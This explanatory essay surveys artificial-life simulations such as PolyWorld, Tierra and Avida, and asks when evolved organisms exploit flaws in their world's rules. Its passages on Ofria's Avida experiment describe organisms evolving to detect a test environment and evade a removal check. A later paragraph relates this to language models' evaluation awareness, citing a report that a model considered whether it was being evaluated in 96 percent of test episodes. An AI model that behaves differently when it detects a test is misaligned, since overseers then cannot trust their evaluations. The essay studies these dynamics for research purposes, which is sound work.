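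A designer can look for such leaks by checking whether energy going in matches energy coming out. One of PolyWorld's graphs tracks the balance of food energy, which should settle at zero if the world conserves energy. A lasting imbalance could reveal a problem even while the population looked healthy. Yaeger says his first clue was that every run kept producing the same dull animals.

### Edge runners and the population cap

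A third population, the edge runners, continually circled the boundary of the world, where walls kept them from falling off. They could eat the bodies of runners that died along the way. They could meet mates simply by moving a little faster or slower than the rest, turning around, or stopping to wait.

In the run shown in *Polyworld Movies*, the edge runners bred so quickly that they soon filled the world to its maximum population. This prevented agents with other habits from reproducing. The runners later evolved to run for most of their lives, then stop in old age and have three or four offspring with others passing by.

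Yaeger had set the maximum population to keep the computation manageable. Once the world was full, a mating could produce a child only after another agent had died. This rule applied equally to all parents, but it favored ways of life that led to more mating attempts. For example, if a full world has 300 agents, 285 of them edge runners, and the runners make 97 of every 100 attempts to mate, the other 15 agents are 5 percent of the population but get only about 3 percent of the vacancies. If they die at the same rate as the runners, their numbers will fall even when there is plenty of food for everyone. Success in a full world depends on filling vacancies, and finding food helps only by keeping an agent alive and fit to breed.

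Running along the walls doesn't look like an exploit in itself. The walls worked as Yaeger intended, and agents also gathered along barriers inside the world. Yaeger thought the behaviour might help explain why some real animals follow walls, since it can arise without an elaborate strategy.

The takeover is a better candidate, because a population cap meant to reduce the computing load ended up determining who could breed. The repair test would be to run the same population with a cap too high to matter, so that food limited its numbers instead. Yaeger reports no such run, so we don't know whether the edge runners would still have displaced their rivals. They might have done so by getting to the food first.

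Later versions of PolyWorld relied less on the cap. They made every agent use more energy as the population grew and less as it shrank. In Williams's ten runs, energy use was normal at 180 agents, and the cap of 300 blocked only four births in total. Further experiments set the cap at 1,000, well above the number of agents the world could feed. Raising energy use is still an artificial limit, but it works through each agent's energy supply, so an agent that forages well has an advantage again.

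Williams also describes "smiting", in which the program makes room for a newborn by killing an existing agent. It can choose the victim at random or from a list of the least fit. Random killing needs no score, although it would probably favour agents that breed early in life. Killing the least fit reintroduces a fitness function to select which agents die.

### Dervishes

Yaeger gave one world open edges, following a thought experiment by neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg about simple vehicles on a table top. Any agent that crossed an edge died at once. A population known as the dervishes evolved there and turned in modest circles. This kept them away from the edges but let them cover enough ground to find food and mates, and the strategy lasted for many hundreds of generations.

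The dervishes did not exploit an error. Their circling may well have depended on the deadly edges, and it might no longer have been an advantage if Yaeger had replaced those edges with walls. But he meant the edges to be deadly, so adding walls would have changed the world without correcting a mistake.

Agents also turned in tight circles in other PolyWorld runs, where Yaeger replaced natural selection with a fitness function that rewarded neural complexity, a measure of how far a brain's activity is both coordinated and specialised. These agents reached much higher complexity than naturally selected ones but appeared to ignore food and mates. Yaeger's explanation, quoted by Williams, is that constant turning gave the visual neurons varied but related activity, which raised the measured complexity. This is ordinary specification gaming, because the circling earned the agents a score rather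 than keeping them alive, as it did for the dervishes.

Although the dervishes didn't rely on an exploit, they still weren't quite what Yaeger had hoped for. He had built PolyWorld on the assumption that evolution was bound to use vision, but he observed that the joggers, cannibals, edge runners and dervishes would all have done just as well blind. Agents that sought out food and circled it while eating appeared only after he changed how genes encoded brains. Correcting a faulty rule removes one unwanted way to succeed, but it doesn't ensure that the behaviour the designer wants will evolve next.

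### How often such errors occur

Detailed accounts of broken energy or birth rules in simulations without a reward function seem to be scarce. In the podcast notes *de facto fitness functions and unexpected early evolution*, Brad Barton, who builds artificial-life simulations, reports that the design of one unintentionally selected for unexpected behaviour in a test population of only two or three individuals. The notes don't identify the rule responsible or describe a fix, so they offer little more than a hint that the problem also occurs outside PolyWorld.

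These errors may be more common than the few published reports suggest. A programmer who finds free energy in a simulation will usually fix the error and has little reason to publish the discarded runs. Yaeger's paper covers the cannibals in one paragraph, and his fullest explanation of what went wrong is in a video caption.

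## Memory and copying rules in worlds of self-copying programs

In Tierra, the success of a self-copying program depends on how the system divides processor time and memory, and on which programs may use one another's code. There are no bodies, food or landscape. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* sets out these rules and describes what evolved under them.

### How Tierra works

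The world is a block of memory called the soup, with room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one hand-written program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long and only copies itself. He had written it to debug the simulator. The language has only 32 instructions, and any random change to one produces another valid instruction, though not necessarily a useful one.

Each organism has its own simulated processor, and the operating system gives each processor in turn a short time slice to execute instructions. To reproduce, an organism requests a free block of memory for its offspring, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and then executes a "divide" instruction that gives the offspring its own processor.

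The ancestor and its descendants fill 80 percent of the soup after executing about 400,000 instructions. From then on, a routine called the reaper makes room by killing the organism at the head of a queue. Newborns join at the back, and an organism moves forward when one of its instructions causes an error, unless the organism ahead has made more errors. Old and faulty programs therefore tend to die first. Because the reaper compares organisms by a criterion that Ray chose, this world departs slightly from one with only births and deaths. But the reaper sets no task, and the organisms discussed below owe their main advantages to other rules.

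Variation comes from random bit flips in memory, more frequent errors during copying, and instructions that occasionally give slightly wrong results.

In Tierra, an organism may write only in its own block of memory and the block reserved for its offspring, but it may read and execute any other organism's code. Ray compares this to a semi-permeable membrane. The write protection is a design choice, and the programming game Core War does without it. *Digital Red Queen* (2026), which uses language models to evolve Core War programs, describes a shared memory where any instruction can be read, overwritten or executed. A standard tactic in Core War is to scatter harmful instructions through memory in the hope of hitting an opponent, which Tierra's rules make impossible.

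Programs also need a way to jump from one part of their code to another. Most machine languages use numerical addresses, which a mutation can easily spoil. Tierra instead uses patterns made from two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest 1110, its complement. Ray borrowed the idea from molecules, which bind through complementary shapes. The ancestor uses these patterns to label its beginning, its end and its copying code. An organism's search for a label can continue past the end of its own code and into a neighbour's.

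### From parasites to cheats

The ancestor's copying code has the label 1100, and the end of its program has the label 1110. A single bit flip can turn the first label into the second. When a mutant with this change measures itself, it treats the changed label in the middle of its program as the end, and calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring are 45 instructions long and have no copying code.

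Such a parasite can reproduce only if a normal organism is nearby. It measures itself and requests a block for its offspring as usual. Then it searches for the label 1100, which its own code lacks, and finds the neighbour's. Its processor executes the neighbour's copying code using the addresses and length in the parasite's registers (the processor's small working stores), so the code copies the parasite rather than the neighbour. When the copying finishes, control returns to the parasite, which divides.

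The parasite obeys the rule against writing in other organisms' memory, because it writes only in its offspring's block. It harms the host only by competing with it. It reproduces faster because it has 45 instructions to copy instead of 80. But when parasites become so common that hosts are scarce, the parasites' searches for copying code fail. These failures count as errors, which move the parasites towards the head of the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. In Ray's experiments without mutation, the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

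Some 79-instruction hosts resisted the 45-instruction parasite, which died out when Ray placed it among them. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could live with these hosts. Ray showed this by putting chosen pairs of organisms in a fresh soup, which is better evidence than watching one type replace another in a crowded population.

Hyper-parasites used the parasites' processors to copy themselves. The one Ray describes has 80 instructions, 19 of which differ from the ancestor's. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying code, the code jumps to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The loop puts the hyper-parasite's address and length in the parasite's registers, and from then on the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

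Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a population of close relatives. Organisms of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Each one jumped to a label at the tail of its neighbour, and the processor ran off the end of the neighbour's code and back into the beginning of its own. Ray calls this sociality, and suggests that selection favoured it because it allowed shorter programs. Sociality also made the organisms vulnerable to cheats of only 27 instructions. A cheat lying between two social organisms could capture a processor as it passed from one to the other and use it to copy itself.

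### Whether the parasites gamed Tierra

An obvious repair test is to prevent organisms from executing each other's code. The 45-instruction parasite would then leave no offspring, since it can't reproduce alone. This would show that parasitism depends on the access rule, but it counts as an environment exploit only if it also depends on a mistake in that rule.

There is a fairly strong case that letting programs read and execute each other's code was not a mistake. Ray distinguished between writing, which he restricted, and reading and executing, which he did not. He also wrote that the operating system and instruction set would determine whether organisms could become predators, parasites or partners. *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray, 1995) advocates letting evolution find forms that "naturally exploit the possibilities inherent in the medium." Parasites fit that aim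 well. They also helped to preserve variety. When Ray ran 20 sizes of host together without mutation, eight survived after 30 million instructions, but when he added a parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite itself.

These statements of intent come from papers written after the first parasites appeared, so they may partly reflect what Ray learned from them. According to Lehman and colleagues, he had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, and was surprised when complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. So he did not foresee the parasites, but he could still have meant to leave the code open.

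The other reading starts from the purpose of the labels, which let the ancestor find its own parts. Ray chose this form of addressing to make programs less fragile under mutation, but parasites use it to reach another program's copying code. This would defeat at least one of Ray's aims, because he hoped to insert useful software into organisms and evolve it to run more efficiently. A program that became shorter by relying on its neighbour's code would be a poor result for an engineer who needed it to work alone.

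Tierra was Ray's project, and the access rule did what he had set it to do. On that reading, the parasites don't count as gaming, though they would if the project had been that engineer's. They show that an unscored world can favour something its designer did not foresee, which is a weaker claim than that such a world can be gamed.

### Processor time for empty memory

A less famous organism, in an appendix to Ray's paper, provides better evidence. It benefited from a mismatch between how Tierra was supposed to allot processor time and how it actually did.

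Ray could make the length of an organism's slice depend on its size:

$$\text{slice} \propto \text{size}^{\,p}$$

If $p$ is below 1, small organisms get more processor time per instruction, so selection favours shrinking. Under such settings, evolution produced a self-copying program of 22 instructions. It made its first copy in 146 processor steps, 5.75 times fewer than the ancestor's 839. The program was about 3.6 times shorter than the ancestor and used about 1.6 times fewer steps per instruction copied. It still did all its own copying, so this was a real gain in efficiency. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions.

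If $p$ equals 1, the rule is meant to be neutral, because a program twice as long gets twice as much time but also has twice as much to copy. In a run with slices equal to size, Ray examined an organism present after 15 billion instructions. Its program was 36 instructions long, but it requested a 72-instruction block of memory for each offspring. It calculated its length and then shifted the binary number one place to the left, which doubles it. Because the operating system based the slice on the size of the block, the organism got twice as much processor time as its program warranted.

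The trick had a cost. The organism also used the doubled length to count how many instructions remained to be copied, so it had to count down by two for each one. Its copying loop handled three instructions per pass and took 18 steps, where 15 would have been enough without the doubling. Ray's figures imply the following for the copying loop alone:

| | Requests 72 | Requests 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to copy the 36-instruction program | 216 | 180 |
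| Slices needed if block size sets the slice | 3 | 5 |
| Slices needed if program length sets the slice | 6 | 5 |

Under Tierra's rule, a program that requests surplus memory cuts its copying time from five slices to three. If slices depended on program length instead, the request would raise the copying time from five slices to six. Ray reports no run with this alternative rule, but given the arithmetic, there is little doubt that it would remove the advantage of requesting surplus memory.

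Ray's description of the rule is also good evidence of what it was meant to do. He describes the slice as proportional to the size of the genome, and says that with $p = 1$ the chance of an instruction being executed does not depend on the size of the organism containing it, but for this organism it did. Tierra's naming system also used block size instead of program length. The number in an organism's name is supposed to give the length of its genome, but the 72 in this organism's name, 72etq, is the size of its block.

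This makes 72etq a convincing environment exploit in a world with no task score. Its advantage resembles that of PolyWorld's parents, who produced well-supplied children without giving up anything themselves. The extra memory harmed the population because memory shortages trigger the reaper, but the reaper kills whichever organism is at the head of its queue, not necessarily the one that requested too much.

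The trick was seen in only one organism from one run, and Ray doesn't report how common it became. He calls it an adaptation and doesn't object to it. Someone who only wanted to see inventive programs might agree, but a researcher who had chosen the neutral setting to study evolution without a bias towards any size would have reason to discard the run.

A program can also win by making others use too much memory. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 tournament in a graduate class taught by Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin. Students submitted programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose extremely distant squares, and it won many games by doing so immediately. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

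Evolution favoured crashing this player's opponents because the player was scored on winning, so the case is not evidence about worlds without a score. The weakness lay in how the opponents handled memory. Opponents that stored only the occupied squares would have survived the distant move, and it would have been a wasted turn. The same collection includes an aircraft simulation that failed because of arithmetic overflow, but that fault was in the simulated physics. A weakness like the opponents' could also matter without a score, because in a world of competing programs, crashing a neighbour might free memory for a program's own offspring.

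### Genome doubling in Avida

Avida places its self-copying programs on a grid. An organism allocates extra memory, copies its program there and splits in two. Experimenters usually start with a hand-written ancestor, as Ray did.

Reviewers of a paper on genetic architecture and sexual reproduction noticed that the data fell into two clusters. Lehman and colleagues report that the populations differed mainly in genome length, which was close to the ancestor's 50 instructions in one group and about twice that in the other.

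The cause was the loop that organisms use to copy themselves. Normally, the loop copies one instruction and then checks whether it was the last. In some organisms, a mutation had inserted a second copy instruction, so the loop checked only after every two copies. This makes no difference to a program with an even number of instructions. But if the program has 51, the loop checks after 50 copies, when one instruction remains, and again after 52, when it has already begun copying the program a second time. A check first coincides with the end of the program after 102 copies, so the offspring contains the whole program twice.

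The loop stops at the first even multiple of the program's length, which is $2L$ for an odd length $L$. Since $2L$ is even, the same loop would not double the offspring's genome again unless another mutation changed its length.

The faulty loop that causes the doubling is part of the organism's own program, so the doubling isn't an environment exploit, even though Lehman and colleagues call this mechanism unanticipated and unintended. Checking after every copy would fix that program without changing the environment. In the Price equation, the doubling itself belongs to transmission, and it matters for selection only if genome length affects the number of descendants.

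Lehman and colleagues don't explain why the doubled genomes persisted. The extra code might have been free to mutate without disrupting reproduction, or the way processor time was allotted might have offset the disadvantage of being longer. Only the second explanation would raise the same question as 72etq, and even then the organisms would have had to copy every instruction for which they received time. The case is weak evidence that unscored worlds can be gamed, though it is good evidence that copying rules can have unplanned consequences.

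### Self-copiers that nobody wrote

Ray supplied Tierra with a program that could already reproduce. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random programs and no fitness function, but found that self-copiers often appeared.

The main experiments used BFF, a version of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. The soup began as 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, the system picked pairs of programs, joined each pair end to end, and ran the result as one program that could modify itself. It then cut the pair apart and returned both halves to the soup. The system never added or removed programs, so a program could reproduce only by overwriting its partner with a copy of itself.

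When one family of copiers takes over, the soup becomes repetitive and compresses much further. The researchers used this to detect takeovers, which happened within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. Switching off random mutation made little difference. Only three in 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, but a hand-written copier placed in the soup took over in 22 percent of runs of that length. The researchers concluded that copiers arose mostly from programs modifying themselves and each other, rather than from lucky starting conditions or mutations.

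Later work by some of the same researchers undercuts part of that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that recognises an individual copier before it has spread. They run a program beside random partners for several generations and check how much of it survives. They could then count how many programs each method had to test, on average, before finding a copier:

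| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, half the bytes valid commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with a byte added that helps align copying | 94,000 |

Interaction was better at finding copiers than completely random sampling, but much worse than random sampling from a well-chosen mixture of bytes. Gradual mutation with the best mixture also beat interaction. The comparison somewhat favors random search, since the researchers used their knowledge of the language to choose the mixture, but it still shows that interaction isn't an especially powerful way to discover copiers. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs in Lisp by random search. Interaction is still essential for takeover, because a program can't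 overwrite another program it never meets.

The designer's choice of language largely determined whether programs in these worlds ever began to reproduce. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single byte could copy itself into a partner, and almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier they could write took 60 bytes. None appeared by chance in billions of executions, even in a variant that allowed a copier of 25 bytes. Hand-written copiers often took over in both versions of SUBLEQ, so reproduction was an advantage there too.

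Experimenters have also changed such worlds to stop unwanted programs from taking over. In Walter Fontana's "Turing gas", which inspired the BFF soup, programs are functions that act on one another to produce new functions. The identity function returns whatever it receives, so when it acts on itself it produces another identity function. It often took over the whole population, so some experiments banned it. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran BFF on one long strip of memory, very simple copiers took over quickly until they moved the starting position of one of the two heads that read and write data.

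These trivial copiers met all of the worlds' requirements for reproduction but weren't what the experimenters hoped for. The incentive didn't match the goal, even though no score was involved. This isn't an environment exploit, because the identity function is supposed to return its input. The experimenters changed the rules to get more interesting results, not to correct an error.

Copiers in a simulated Z80, a real 8-bit microprocessor, are a more borderline case. The stack, an area of memory where a processor stores temporary values, began at the far end of the two joined programs, inside the second program's half. An ordinary instruction for storing a value therefore wrote into the neighbour's memory, and early copiers reproduced by repeating this instruction. If the stack had begun in the first program's half, they would have overwritten themselves instead. The stack's position made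 this way of copying easy, but the copying was still legitimate. Reproduction depended on writing in a neighbour's memory, so the researchers had no rule against it.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task to a similar world. Before a program could interact, the system tested whether it could calculate a particular polynomial. Success raised its chance of interacting from 30 percent to as much as 100 percent. This world therefore had a task score, but a program still had to copy itself to reproduce.

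The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes of their programs for copying. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they overwrote programs that could do the calculations but couldn't reproduce as well. Later copiers were more compact, which left room for calculation too, and the number of solved tasks rose again. When the researchers removed the instructions that made compact copying easiest, a different compact method evolved, though more slowly.

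The researchers also penalised programs for taking too many steps during the test. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to distinguish the test from a real interaction. The test put its input, a number from 0 to 15, in a part of the processor called register D, whereas real interactions always began with D at zero. Some programs stopped early only when D was not zero, which reduced their penalty in the test but still let them copy themselves during interactions.

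These programs still calculated the right answer, so they hadn't cheated on the task, but their behaviour depended on an incidental difference in how the researchers set up the two situations. Putting random numbers in D during real interactions would remove the cue and would probably make some of these programs stop before they could reproduce. Such a difference can do more damage when the test decides which organisms survive, as it did for Avida organisms that stopped replicating whenever an experimenter tested them.

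## Tests that remove unwanted organisms

An experimenter who sets no target can still choose which organisms to remove. A rule for removal looks easier to write than a fitness function because it requires only a way to detect unwanted organisms. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, used such a rule to stop his organisms from evolving faster reproduction. Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, report that it failed twice before he found a version that worked.

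### Ofria's experiment

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms in Avida can improve by replicating faster, for instance by performing tasks that earn extra processor time, or by becoming more robust, so that a random change to their program is less likely to break it. Robustness may matter more than speed when mutations are frequent, because a fast program gains little if most of its copies don't work. To study robustness separately, Ofria tried to hold the replication rate constant.

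He set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred. It then ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system removed it. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.

This rule set only an upper limit, so a mutant that replicated slowly or not at all could stay. That was reasonable because Ofria needed harmful mutations to remain possible in order to study robustness against them, and a program that really couldn't replicate would leave no descendants anyway.

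Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise. He discovered that the test environment gave every mutant the same input numbers, while organisms in the live world received random ones. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. The rule allowed organisms that looked sterile in the test, so they passed and then replicated faster than their ancestors in the live world.

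*Testing Darwin* (2005), a short news item, gives a slightly different version, in which the organisms "played dead" by not processing numbers during the test. This could also have worked, because an organism that skipped its tasks would not have gained the extra speed that Ofria was looking for.

A program could "recognise" the test by behaving differently when certain numbers arrived, without knowing it was being tested. This can take only a short check. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) describes Avida's inputs as three random strings of 32 binary digits. If Ofria's organisms received similar inputs, a program could check just ten of those digits and halt if they matched the test's. It would halt in every test, but only once in 1,024 times on random inputs.

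Lehman and colleagues don't say in what order the mutations occurred, but the halting mutation may have come first. A mutant that halts when given the test's numbers passes, because its measured rate is zero. Halting gives it no advantage in the live world, so it might spread slowly or by luck. But its descendants also score zero in the test, so any later mutation that speeds them up goes undetected. This would explain why the rates stayed flat for a time before they rose.

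### Performing a task half the time

As a first fix, Ofria gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as those in the live world. This helped, but replication rates continued to improve. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the task afterwards.

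A program can do this without its own source of randomness. For example, it could perform the task only when an input number is odd. Random inputs would then determine whether it performs the task, both in the test and in the live world.

If an organism performs the task with probability $q$, and the test detects the extra speed whenever it does so, the organism passes one test with probability $1-q$. It passes $n$ independent tests with probability

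$$(1-q)^n$$

Ofria's system tested each mutant once. The following table shows the expected results if an experimenter instead tested each mutant several times and removed it if it performed the task in any test. The last column assumes that performing the task doubles an organism's speed, as each rewarded task did in Clune and colleagues' experiments, and that the organism performs it either throughout its life or not at all.

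| Chance of performing the task | Passes 1 test | Passes 5 tests | Passes 10 tests | Average gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 10% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 1% |

Ten tests would catch almost all organisms that perform the task half the time, but would miss most of those that perform it one time in a hundred. Catching one of these with 95 percent probability would take about 300 tests per mutant.

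More testing therefore favours organisms that perform the task less often. A rough measure of a mutant's prospects is its chance of passing multiplied by its average gain, or $q(1-q)^n$, which is highest when $q = 1/(n+1)$. The best strategy is to perform the task half the time with one test, as in Lehman and colleagues' example, and about 9 percent of the time with ten. The measure's maximum value also falls, from 0.25 to about 0.035, so repeated testing would slow the rise in replication rates without necessarily stopping it.

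Organisms also face repeated tests from one generation to the next. Ofria's system tested an organism only if it carried a new mutation, so exact copies of a successful mutant entered the population freely. Suppose that a fraction $m$ of offspring carry new mutations, and that these mutations make no other difference. Compared with a lineage that never performs the task, one that performs it half the time produces 1.5 times as many offspring but loses $m/2$ of them to the test. Its relative growth is

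$$1.5\left(1-\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

If a fifth of offspring carry mutations, the lineage grows 1.35 times as fast as its rivals and spreads. If more than two thirds do, it grows more slowly than its rivals and shrinks. Ofria was interested in high mutation rates, where testing would be frequent, but a larger speed gain could make up for the frequent testing. Two tasks that together quadruple an organism's speed would raise its average to 2.5 times normal if it performed both half the time. Even if every offspring were tested and half were removed, the lineage would still grow 1.25 times as fast as its rivals.

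The fix that worked eliminated the separate test. Ofria tracked replication rates along each lineage in the live world, and the system removed any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could no longer replicate slowly while being measured and quickly afterwards. It gained speed only by performing the task, and that speed led to its removal.

The evasions count as environment exploits under the repair test. Ofria meant to remove organisms that replicated faster in the live world, but the program removed those that replicated faster in a brief trial elsewhere. Once he made the program follow the rule he intended, evasion no longer gave organisms an advantage. Lehman and colleagues don't give run counts or replication rates, or show the evolved programs. Still, Ofria changed the screening rule twice in response to what he saw, which is more informative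 than a single unexplained surprise.

### Whether the experiment had a score

The experiment falls between a scored and an unscored world. Evolution in Avida does not proceed "toward a target specified in advance", as Caltech put it in an account of a study of high mutation rates, which compared 40 pairs of organisms and varied only the mutation rate. But Avida's task rewards were switched on in the experiment, so the speed that Ofria's test was supposed to catch came at least partly from a task score.

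The organisms earned the extra time from that score as intended, by performing the tasks, but they evaded the removal rule. That rule conflicted with the score, because it was meant to remove organisms for becoming faster and the score rewarded them for it.

It's unclear how much of this would have happened without the rewards. A program can also replicate faster by copying itself more efficiently, and halting during the test would conceal that too. But the tasks required input numbers, and without tasks organisms might not have evolved to read the numbers that revealed the test. It is also probably easier to evolve to perform a task some of the time than to evolve a copying loop that is efficient only some of the time. The experiment is strong evidence that organisms can evolve to evade a rule for removing them, but weaker evidence that they would do so in a world with only births and deaths.

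Language models provide a present-day parallel. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of episodes in a pre-deployment test. The causes differ, because in Avida the test removed the organisms that failed to evade it, and the survivors inherited a response to that particular test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) attributes language models' increasing awareness of tests to their growing general capabilities, which could let a model recognise a test it has never encountered. A model may also consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result.

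### Code that protects other code

The robustness that Ofria wanted to study can also disrupt an experiment. In genetic programming, which evolves programs to perform a task, early researchers found that their programs kept growing. Much of the code could be deleted without changing a program's behaviour. According to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), early studies found that such code made up most of the genome. This growth, known as bloat, eventually made evolution extremely slow because the enormous programs took so long to run.

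Genetic programming normally has an explicit fitness function. Junk code doesn't improve a program's own score, but it can protect the scores of the program's offspring. Programs are often bred by crossover, which swaps parts of two parents. The more junk a parent contains, the more likely a swap is to replace junk and leave the useful code intact. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces this explanation to Andrew Singleton.

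The same applies to mutation. Suppose a program needs 20 instructions to work, and copying always changes one instruction at random. Any change to a needed instruction breaks the program. If the program has 25 instructions, 20 percent of its offspring will work. If it has 100, including 80 that do nothing, 80 percent will work. Two parents of these lengths could have the same score and number of offspring, but the longer one would have four times as many working offspring.

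In the Price equation for performance, this difference first appears in the transmission term, because the shorter program's offspring lose more of their parent's ability. In the next generation it also affects selection, because broken offspring score badly and leave few descendants. Even if the fitness function measures performance accurately, what spreads also depends on how reliably parents pass that performance on.

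*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) tested this explanation in a simulated ecosystem of competing agents. Junk code that the agents executed died out because it used up their limited computing time. But unexecuted junk accumulated, and longer programs did better than shorter ones that executed identical code. In these runs, a mutation could strike each program only once. The advantage disappeared when each instruction had its own chance of mutating. If that chance were 1 percent, for example, 20 needed instructions would all survive copying about 82 percent of the time, however much junk surrounded them.

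Whether the longer programs exploited an error depends on how the experimenters meant mutation to work. If they meant every instruction to face the same risk, allowing only one mutation per program was a mistake, and fixing it passed the repair test. If they wanted one mutation per program, the rules worked as intended and still favoured junk. The case suggests that bloat can arise when agents compete, even if no formula scores their performance on a task.

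Protection may not be the only cause of bloat. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) describes another explanation, which requires only crossover and selection by fitness. Crossover produces some programs larger than their parents and some smaller. If programs below a certain size can't perform the task well, selection removes many of the small ones, and the average size rises even if the junk protects nothing.

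Either way, this is a poor result for someone who wants better programs. In the 100-instruction example, four out of five mutations do nothing, so beneficial changes take longer to appear. *The Struggle for Existence* suggests that unexecuted code may help by supplying material for complex adaptations later. But Lehman and colleagues say the usual effect conflicts with the programmer's aim, because evolution reduces the effects of the random changes it needs to make progress.

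### Populations that lowered their own mutation rate

Clune and colleagues let organisms in Avida inherit their own mutation rates and found that selection did not settle on a rate that balanced the risks of too few and too many mutations. Too few leave a population with little to select from, and too many ruin most offspring. Engineers have long hoped that evolution could choose the rate for them.

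They first ran 50 populations at each of 15 fixed mutation rates, from one mutation per 100,000 genomes to ten per genome in each generation, for about 15,000 generations. Each population had 3,600 organisms with genomes of 100 instructions. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome. They then let the rate evolve, starting some populations at ten mutations per genome and others at one per thousand genomes. Both groups ended far below 4.6, and the populations that started at ten passed through the best rate on the way down.

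The cost was enormous. Clune and colleagues measured fitness as expected growth relative to the ancestor. Because each rewarded task doubled an organism's speed, it's easier to interpret the results as numbers of doublings:

| Mutation rate | Final fitness, in powers of ten | Equivalent number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.6 per genome | 14.45 | 48 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
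| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

To see why the mutation rate fell, the researchers put organisms with the best long-run rate in competition with otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The non-mutating organisms drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs. At 4.6 mutations per genome, fewer than 1 percent of offspring are exact copies of their parent, and most mutations that have an effect are harmful. Accurate copying therefore gives an immediate advantage, and a mutating lineage may die out before a valuable improvement arises.

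In the main experiment, each change to the mutation rate multiplied or divided it, so it could become very small but never reach zero. Lehman and colleagues' summary that evolution turned mutation off entirely is therefore a slight exaggeration.

This experiment combined natural selection and task rewards in the same way as Ofria's. Clune and colleagues also ran a simpler version with an explicit fitness function, which depended only on how many copies of a key instruction an organism had. In that version, the organisms no longer copied themselves, and the preferred number of instruction copies changed every 300 generations.

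In the simpler version, the researchers could control how hard it was to improve. The mutation rate evolved to nearly the best value when each step in the right direction helped, or when organisms had to cross only a narrow range of unfit intermediates. When the range was wider, organisms needed several changes to improve, and these were useless or harmful until the last one. The best long-run mutation rate was then higher, but the evolved rate fell. A lower rate also made the next improvement take longer to find, which gave organisms with still lower rates more time to take over.

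Mutation rates declined because accurate copying produces fewer broken offspring. This was not an environment exploit, since every rule worked as the researchers intended. They had hoped that selection would favour what was best for the population over thousands of generations, but it favoured what left more descendants over the next few dozen. The explicit fitness function neither caused this problem nor prevented it. For complex problems, Clune and colleagues expect that a high mutation rate fixed by the experimenter will often work better than one that evolves.

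## Errors in simulated and real physics

Parents in PolyWorld could have children without losing energy because Yaeger had left that loss out of the rules for birth. A simulated world can also create energy from nothing when its programmer has written the right physical laws, because a computer can only approximate those laws.

### How a time step creates energy

A physics engine is software that calculates how simulated objects move and collide. In each short time step, it works out the forces on every object, updates the objects' speeds and positions, and checks whether any of them now overlap. The simplest update method is the Euler method, which keeps speed and force at their starting values throughout the step.

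A weight on a frictionless spring shows what goes wrong. Let $x$ be its distance from the resting point, $v$ its speed and $h$ the length of the time step. The spring accelerates the weight back towards the resting point at a rate of $\omega^2 x$. Here $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per second, so a full swing takes $2\pi/\omega$ seconds. The Euler method gives a new position and speed of:

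$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

For each unit of mass, the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the spring is $E = \tfrac12(v^2+\omega^2x^2)$. After one step it becomes:

$$E' = \tfrac12\left[(v-h\omega^2x)^2+\omega^2(x+hv)^2\right] = (1+\omega^2h^2)\,E$$

When we multiply out the brackets, the terms containing $xv$ cancel, and the extra terms that remain are squares, so they can't be negative. The simulated spring therefore gains energy at every step, whereas a real spring without friction would keep its energy constant.

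The size of the gain depends heavily on how fast the weight swings. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the engine takes 100 steps per simulated second, and the gains compound:

| Frequency (radians per second) | Time for one swing | Gain per step | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 s | 0.04% | 1.04 times the original |
| 10 | 0.63 s | 1% | 2.7 times |
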